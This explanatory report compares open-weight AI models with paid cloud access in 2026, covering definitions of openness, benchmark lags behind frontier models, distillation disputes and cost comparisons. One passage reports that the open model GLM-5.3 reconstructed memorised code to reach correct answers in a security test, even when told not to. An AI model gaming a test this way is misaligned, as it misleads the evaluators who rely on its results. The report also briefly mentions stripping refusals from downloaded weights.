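# Open and public access to advanced AI versus paid cloud services: the trade-offs and the policy options

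## What open access and cloud-hosted access mean

Advanced AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and tools that write code or analyse documents, reach the public in two main ways. Most people send requests over the internet to a model running on a company's computers, often for a fee. Some developers also publish the model itself, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control. The strongest downloadable models come mainly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Governments, businesses and researchers disagree about which route deserves support, and for which models, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because people use the word "open" for several things that don't always occur together.

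### Weights, tokens and other basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network: data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, software shows the network examples of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

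Training a model produces a set of files containing its weights, which developers usually call "parameters". Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps dated notes on model releases, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. Much of the argument about release depends on how much more it costs to make a model than to copy one.

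Running a finished model is called inference. The computer splits the user's text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, passes them through the model's weights and produces a reply one token at a time. Providers also bill by the token. According to Willison, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. People typically use a hosted model through an app or website, while a customer's software uses an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A shop can use an API to build a customer-service bot on a model that another firm runs.

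A hosted product contains more than the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the model, without the safeguards the developer built around it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on radiological images. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it requires only the teacher's answers, a rival can copy some of the abilities of a model it cannot download. Developers forbid this in their terms of service, but the analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison, thinks a ban is nearly impossible to enforce because distilling is "literally just querying the API".

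### The steps from closed to open

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. The table uses slightly different levels to include vetted access, free tiers and competing hosts.

| Step | Example | What the user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Google's Flamingo | Nothing directly; outsiders see only published results | Everything |
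| Trusted access | Anthropic's Mythos at its launch | Vetted organisations send requests to a model that the public cannot use | Who gets in, for what purpose and for how long |
| Paid API or subscription | Claude Opus 5.5 | Send requests, build products, sometimes fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's servers | Price, filters, usage records, account closures, the date of retirement |
| Free tier | ChatGPT without a subscription | Use an app or website, usually within limits | The same, plus which model free users get and how much of it |
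| Open-weight model on competing hosts | Kimi K3 through OpenRouter | Choose among firms that run the same weights, and move between them | Its own service and the licence terms |
| Downloadable weights | Qwen 3.8 27B | Run the model offline, inspect it, fine-tune it, strip out its refusals, pass on copies | The licence, which it can enforce only in court |
| Full open-source release | OLMo | All of that, and also study how the developer made the model and build a changed version | Very little |

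The freedoms do not increase with every row of the table. A free user generally gets less than a paying one, and the free tier is listed later only because it reaches more people. Competing hosts can offer a model only once its weights are released (or the developer has licensed them privately), so independent hosting and downloadable weights usually arrive together. They differ in who operates the machine. Someone who rents Kimi K3 from an independent host no longer depends on Moonshot but still sends data to another company's server.

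A single model can also become several steps more open within a few weeks. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. In late November Z.ai offered GLM-5.4 only to subscribers of its coding plan, and promised to release the weights after what it called "safety hardening". A company may also choose differently from one model to the next. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May, but decided in July to release those of Qwen 3.8 Max. Willison notes this reversal and Thompson's guess that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source influenced it.

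The biggest change comes when a developer makes the weights public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that before then the developer can update filters, watch for misuse, revoke access or shut the model down. Afterwards, it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved it can post it elsewhere. Anthropic stopped well short of publishing the weights of Mythos. It withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities and offered it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing.

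### Four meanings of "open"

People who call an AI model open may mean that it costs nothing, that anyone may have it, that users can modify it, or that the public owns or governs it. Any of these can be true without the others.

Anyone can use the free version of ChatGPT, but nobody outside OpenAI can see or alter its weights. Kimi K3's weights are free to download and its licence permits changes, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, which few individuals or small firms will buy. Most people therefore still need a cloud service to use a trillion-parameter open-weight model, though they may have a choice of suppliers. Seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Small models need less hardware, and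 Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, runs on a well-equipped laptop.

Restrictions can exclude some people from both hosted and downloadable models. Sellers of hosted models refuse customers in some countries, and Willison describes a resale market, mostly in China, whose buyers partly want to get around such limits. Meta's licences for some later downloadable Llama models withhold rights from individuals in the European Union.

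Public ownership is the rarest of the four. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta are companies, and publishing one model gives outsiders no say in the next. A Swiss consortium of public institutions released Apertus, with its weights, data and code, in September 2025. BigScience, an international research collaboration, had earlier released BLOOM with all three, but its licence limited how it could be used. A government could also pay for a model, own it outright and offer it only through a hosted service, which would make it public AI, but closed.

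### Open weights, open source and "openwashing"

"Open source" had a settled meaning in software long before language models. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* (Young, 2026) traces the term to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, which held that people should be free to run, study, change and share programs, and so needed the source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition for software, published a version for AI in 2024. It keeps four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it.

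The hard part was deciding what takes the place of source code. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a developer must supply the code that prepared the data, the code that trained the model, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that it can legally share. Data falls into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on, must come with the release.
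- For public data, which others can inspect online, the developer must say where to find it.
- For obtainable data, such as a collection for sale, it must say where to get it.
- Data that nobody may share, such as patient records, needs a description detailed enough for another hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients.

Young repeats a common claim that the definition requires the training data, but this overstates the requirement. Some critics think the definition should require the data, because nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without it. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine altogether.

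Even the looser standard excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tested it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. None of the models that passed is near the frontier in late 2026.

An open-weight release normally includes the trained parameters but not the training code or data. The Open Source Initiative objects that outsiders then cannot replicate the training or trace the source of a bias. Marcus's *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* goes further, arguing that users cannot customise such a model to "remotely the same degree". This is right about rebuilding a model but understates what fine-tuning can do. A group can improve a model's performance in a minority language using the weights and a good set of examples, without the original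 training data. However, an auditor needs that data to determine whether the model saw the test questions during training.

"Openwashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing", is the charge that a company claims credit for openness while withholding much of the substance. Meta is the usual target because it calls Llama open source but restricts its use in the licence and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, publishes the code to run the models but not the code that trained them. The open-source label has commercial value because it attracts engineers and customers. The Open Source Initiative also has a stake in the dispute, since its mission is to promote open source.

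Moonshot has been more careful, and Willison credits it for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source", as K3's licence would not qualify as open source. Any firm that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the K3.1 Pro licence has a similar condition and also requires very large products to display the model's name. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so the hosting clause protects its business from the biggest cloud companies.

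### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The modern dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing fears of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. It never published the weights of GPT-3, the 2020 successor, and instead sold access through an API. Meta released the weights of Llama in February 2023, at first under terms that barred commercial use. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. That August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Chinese releases grew very large during 2026. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 had been the largest in the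 country's industry, at 1.6 trillion parameters each. Kimi K3 surpassed them in July with 2.8 trillion. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *Kimi K3*, K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1.

### What to compare

A single scale from closed to open misses differences between the parts of an AI system. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law-review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide a system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open, and a closed component can cancel much of the benefit of an open one. They give the example of an open-weight model that runs only on a few proprietary chip clusters, so the clusters' owners still constrain it in practice.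 They count electricity as part of computing, because a developer with a private power deal can build what a competitor waiting years for a grid connection cannot. They argue that policymakers are wrong to treat "open" as a yes-or-no property, usually of the weights.

Zhang concedes that the two-way split is crude but keeps it because developers do face a yes-or-no decision about publishing weights. That approach seems better for analyzing misuse, because a company can stop publishing its system prompts but cannot take back a model's weights once they are released. Nobel and colleagues' approach is more useful for judging who benefits from a release, since free weights do little for someone who can neither buy the hardware nor find a host.

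The comparison therefore has to be made for a specific model and purpose. A hospital, ministry or small firm choosing a model needs to compare the best hosted model with the best one it could download or rent elsewhere on the same date. It needs to consider how well each does the job, what each costs including hardware and staff, how hard it would be to change supplier, and who could cut off the service. A developer or government deciding about the release of a model's weights has to compare what would happen with and without the release, by asking which safeguards would disappear, how much harm would become possible that existing tools do not already allow, and how much defenders and researchers would gain. The answers for a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop may be quite different from those for a model a hundred times its size.

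## How far downloadable models lag behind the best hosted ones

Downloadable models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones. Researchers measure the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. As of early December 2026, the best open-weight model is about three months behind on a broad index of ability. Estimates of the lag in hacking skills, made in July and October, range from four to seven months. On individual tests, the gap can range from zero to very large.

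### How to calculate the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between the public release of its weights and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the same test.

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the model's lag at release at 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong release, so it is smallest on launch day.

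Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June. Buntz (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* that Fable 5 became unavailable internationally three days after its launch, under US export controls, and returned on 1 July. Counting from that date cuts Ergo's lag to 153 days, so differences of a few weeks between published estimates don't mean much.

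The choice of index matters more. In *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), Artificial Analysis describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. Raschka chose the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index.

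Other general estimates are close to Raschka's. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months on that index since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can finish half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

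Mozilla's estimate applies to open models that somebody else hosts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model in Mozilla's comparison, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below it. A small organisation running a model on its own machine therefore lags by more than Mozilla's estimate.

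The lag varies from release to release and has stayed at several months for most of two years. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These figures show no steady trend, so they don't support one technology executive's prediction to NDTV, for *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026), that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

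### The lag in cybersecurity

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months, based on two tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

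AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck on them because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles with long tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

Epoch AI based its estimate on an index that merges about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks developed by others. Most of them measure whether a model can write an exploit, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

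*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) suggests a slightly shorter gap. This Anthropic paper, written in late September, reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic competes with free models and has a reason to stress their dangers. The paper also compares a kind of ability rather than a score, so its finding is compatible with Barry's figure.

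It isn't clear whether open models lag more or less in cybersecurity than they do overall. NIST, the US standards agency, found the open model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite, with a lag of four months overall and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The two organizations used different tests and partly different models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

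### Ergo's scores on different tests

Amazon (2026) published an unusually wide comparison when it released Ergo. The table shows seven of the twelve tests, all scored out of 100, with higher scores being better.

| Test | Who ran it | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | Amazon | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Independent leaderboard | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
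| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Amazon for the open models, independent leaderboard for the closed ones | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Amazon for the open models, independent leaderboard for the closed ones | 29.3 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Amazon | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's unpublished tasks) | Amazon | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
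| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's unpublished tasks) | Amazon | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Whether open models appear to have caught up with closed ones depends on the benchmark. On DeepSWE, both open models beat Opus 5.5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model that Amazon listed. But on Terminal-Bench Science, Opus 5.5 solves nearly three times as many tasks as Ergo.

On the science test, Ergo's score of 21.3 is more than double those of Opus 4.8 (9.0) and GPT-5.5 (6.3), the closed models of the previous generation. Closed models have improved so quickly on this test that an open model can be less than one generation behind and still solve only about a third as many tasks. Buyers should therefore consider scores on work like their own as well as the lag in months.

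Amazon drew its unpublished tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and considers them the most objective test because it kept them out of Ergo's training data. However, Amazon wrote the tasks, ran them and made one of the models being compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks but loses on all three of Amazon's own. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to well-known tests, or Amazon may have trained Ergo on work that resembles its tasks, and outsiders can't check which. Opus 5.5's lead over Ergo on Amazon's tasks is easier to believe, since Amazon had little reason to make its new model look worse (though it is also a large investor in Anthropic).

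### The reception of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 had already started an argument about benchmarks in the summer of 2026. Moonshot opened its API on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Within hours of its release, K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (Hindustan Times, 2026) called it only slightly less capable than the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

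Opinion of Kimi K3 cooled after people had used it for a week. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* (2026) described the early technical verdict as "kind of 'meh'" and noted that K3 used far more tokens than its American counterparts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), thought it was a very good model but at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six months. Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or Sol.

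Official testers found a wide gap in cyber capabilities. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They tested the models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% and never took full control. In the simulated company network, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

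### Why the real gap may be larger

Semafor compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is fairly easy. A developer can train a model on questions like those in the test, or the answers may already be in text the developer collected from the web. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. It used only about 110 data points, and its exact figures are out of date because it predates the 2026 models. The larger lag on private tests fits the experience with K3 and the results on Amazon's unpublished tasks.

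There is also direct evidence of memorised answers. The security firm Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model reproduced such code even when told not to. But Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the practice inflates scores for both open and closed models, and it shortens the measured lag only if open models do it more.

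Counting only released models understates the gap. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a closed model, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about two months before it released Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a variant of that earlier model. If Mythos Preview already performed at Fable 5's level, Ergo is about eight months behind what Anthropic had built, rather than six. OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict unseen text also include an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Unreleased models matter to a government that wants to know how long it has before a new ability becomes downloadable, but not to a shop choosing a customer-service bot, which can only buy what is on sale.

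### What keeps the lag short

Much of a modern model's skill comes from practice in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic marking. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and Interconnects argues that trailing companies, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

Published designs also help. K3 uses a widely known design called a "mixture of experts", which divides a model into specialised parts and runs only a few at a time (16 of 896 in K3). *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Moonshot's estimate that two newer features, designed to help information persist across the model's layers, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power and data into ability. Anyone who downloads K3 can study how these features work. American limits on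 chip exports have pushed Chinese developers to seek this kind of efficiency.

Chinese companies still need chips and have rented Nvidia processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the United States tightened its rules on such rentals in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) cites reports that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result, while DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips.

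### The dispute over distillation

The most contested explanation is that Chinese developers distil American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July the White House accused a Chinese lab of covertly distilling Fable 5 to build K3. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation.

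Defenders of distillation reply that everybody does it. Companies routinely train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones, and DeepSeek openly used R1 to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Critics of Anthropic add that it trained Claude on other people's writing, and that in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These are fair points about the technique, but they don't address the deception and broken terms of service at issue in the complaint about fake accounts. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic loses customers to cheaper models that resemble its own and Moonshot's reputation depends on people believing it did the work itself.

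Outsiders can make only informed guesses about how much distillation helped K3, because they cannot compare it with a version trained without Claude's answers. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, cited by Buntz, argues that K3 is too strong to have come from straight distillation of Fable, which had been continuously available only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 appeared. This is a good argument against Fable as the main source, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers or longer use of older Claude models. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's strength but was nowhere near the only reason for it, and adds that Moonshot would do it even for a small benefit. Interconnects argues that the focus on distillation leads people to overlook the importance of training environments.

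Future releases may provide better evidence. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if such measures hold Chinese developers back. But the limits on chip rental tightened at about the same time, so the cause of any increase would be hard to isolate. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag in November is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the new defences appeared.

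## What each kind of access costs

Users of advanced AI can pay a monthly subscription, pay per token for a closed model or for an open-weight model hosted by someone else, or download a model and pay to run it themselves. In late 2026 a hosted open-weight model is often the cheapest choice for large amounts of work that it can do well. Self-hosting rarely saves money unless the machines are busy almost all the time.

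### Current prices

Subscriptions suit people who use an app, and their price doesn't depend directly on tokens. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes an OpenAI researcher who says $20 a month now buys access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists the larger ChatGPT plans, which capped messages to the previous Astra, at $100 and $200 a month. At API rates, $20 would buy only 500,000 tokens of Astra output, so heavy users pay less by subscribing. That discount may not last, because RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are subsidising use and will eventually need to charge enough to make a profit. RedMonk is an analyst firm whose customers include Amazon and Google.

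API customers pay the token prices in the table below. The last column gives the cost of reading a million tokens and writing 200,000 with each model.

| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $4.00 |
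| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, hosted by Moonshot | $2 | $10 | $4.00 |
| Ergo | Open-weight, hosted by Amazon | $1 | $3 | $1.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |

The Fable price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the Ergo price from ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026). The Astra price is calculated from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which reports a 20% cut from the $10 and $50 that OpenAI charged for Astra's predecessor. The example job comes from Trading Center's *Amazon lancia Ergo e Trainium3SR*, which also notes that Ergo costs 10% more if the work has to stay in the United States. Anthropic charges the same 10% extra.

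Open-weight models are not always cheaper. Luna, a small closed model, costs an eighth as much as Ergo for the example job. OpenAI had already cut the price of an earlier Luna by about 80% in July, three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the company attributed the cut to more efficient systems, and that it was also under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

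Both kinds of host also give a large discount on input that the model has recently processed. This greatly reduces the cost of running AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps and typically resend their whole history to the model at each step. Repeated input costs 20 cents per million tokens on Fable 5.2 and 3 cents on Ergo.

### The cost of a finished task

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same token prices, but on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, OpenAI puts Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and it ran Fable at its maximum effort setting and Astra at its "xhigh" setting. Even so, a twentyfold difference between two models with identical prices shows that token price alone is a poor predictor of what a task will cost.

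A more useful figure is the cost of each task that the model completes correctly:

cost per finished task = tokens used × price per token ÷ success rate

The division accounts for failures. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, for each success.

The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) estimated how many tokens several models generated per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August. The calculation below treats a model's index score as its success rate, which is only roughly right because the index averages nine different tests.

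| | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per task | 48,000 | 26,000 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $30 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.72 | $0.78 |
| Success rate | 57% | 59% |
| Cost per finished task | $1.26 | $1.32 |

K3 cost half as much per token as Sol but only about 5% less per finished task, because it wrote nearly twice as many tokens. OpenAI later listed Sol at $20 per million output tokens, which lowers its cost per task to 88 cents, well below K3's at K3's August price. These figures exclude the cost of input, and The Brooks Review had to infer the number of tasks in the index, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

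Wordiness was already a problem for open-weight models in 2025. The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models* describes tests by Nous Research, a developer of open models, in which DeepSeek and Qwen models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was an exception, so the wordiness comes from how a developer trains a model, not from releasing its weights.

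On the unpublished coding tasks described in the previous section, Amazon reports an average cost per attempt of $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dividing by their success rates gives a cost per finished task of $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi. Amazon did not publish costs for the closed models, but one of them, Fable 5.2, solved 78.7% of the tasks, so it would match Ergo's cost per finished task at $1.70 per attempt. Its tokens cost about 7 to 13 times as much as Ergo's, so it would have to use less than a fifth as many to reach that figure.

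That calculation leaves out the cost of spotting failures. If an engineer spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt, Ergo's cost per finished task rises to about $79, nearly all of it for the engineer. Fable could then cost $11.87 per attempt, more than eight times as much as Ergo, and still match that figure. Cheap models are therefore most attractive where software can check the answer, as with code that has good automatic tests. Repeated attempts don't help with a task that the cheap model can never do.

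### When self-hosting pays

Anyone can download Ergo for free, but Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Amazon has not said what hardware the model needs. Its size gives a fair idea. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, 1.1 trillion weights take up 1.1 terabytes of chip memory. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each reduces that to 0.55 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Each conversation in progress takes up additional memory.

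devfloor9's *Custom Model Deployment Guide* lists 1,128 gigabytes of memory for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1,536 for one with eight of the newer B200s. An 8-bit Ergo would leave only 28 gigabytes free on the H200 server, so in practice it needs the B200s. (The guide to vLLM's *Ring 1T FP8*, a model of 1 trillion parameters, does fit it onto a single eight-chip server, but one example takes up 97% of the memory.) A 4-bit Ergo would fit on the H200 server with half the memory to spare.

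The guide lists the H200 server on Amazon's cloud at $12 an hour, or $8,760 for a 730-hour month. This is a "spot" price, for spare capacity that Amazon can take back at short notice, so a dependable server would cost more.

If a customer sends three input tokens for every output token, Ergo costs an average of $1.50 per million tokens on Amazon's API. The monthly rent would buy 5.84 billion tokens at that price, so self-hosting saves money only if the customer uses more than that each month. That is about 2,200 tokens a second, day and night, or roughly 200 of Amazon's coding tasks a day. If two thirds of the input qualified for the repeated-input discount, the average API price would drop to about $1.02 and the break-even would rise to 8.6 billion tokens.

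One server may not be able to handle that much work. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, measured the speed of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra with 256 requests running at once. A server with H100 chips, the generation before the H200, generated 979 tokens a second, and four chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family generated 3,404. The next table shows what an hour of that work would cost at Ergo's API prices, assuming Ergo runs at the same speed.

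| Share of the time the chips are busy | H100 server | Four Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $11.00 | $38.30 |
| 50% | $5.50 | $19.15 |
| 25% | $2.75 | $9.60 |

An eight-chip H100 server also rents for $12 an hour on devfloor9's list, so it doesn't quite pay for itself even when it runs nonstop. Lambda calls the H100 result provisional because the software completed only 229 of 512 requests, and better software might make the server slightly profitable. Idle time matters more than any such improvement. An office that uses its server 40 hours a week keeps it busy less than a quarter of the time, and would pay $12 in rent for work that Amazon sells for under $3. Four Blackwell chips would pay for themselves at full load if they rented for less than $38 an hour, but at a quarter of that load the rent would have to be below $10.

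A host has a cost advantage that a single customer can't easily match. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, but it can use one reading to serve a whole batch of requests. A host with thousands of customers in different time zones can keep those batches full.

Staff costs make the comparison worse for small users. Half the time of an engineer who costs $180,000 a year adds $7,500 a month, which raises the break-even from 5.84 to 10.8 billion tokens, probably more than one H200 server can process. Spread over ten servers, the same half-time would add only about 9% to the rent. The rent already includes electricity. An organisation that buys its own server must pay for power separately, but the purchase price and idle time matter much more. A server drawing 10 kilowatts around the clock uses only about $880 of electricity a month at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

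Claims about the savings from self-hosting often compare a downloaded open-weight model with an expensive closed one. Self-hosting Ergo would break even with using Fable 5.2 at only about 550 million tokens a month, before staff costs. But Amazon would process that many tokens on Ergo for about $820. Nearly all of the saving comes from choosing a cheaper model, which the customer can use without running a server.

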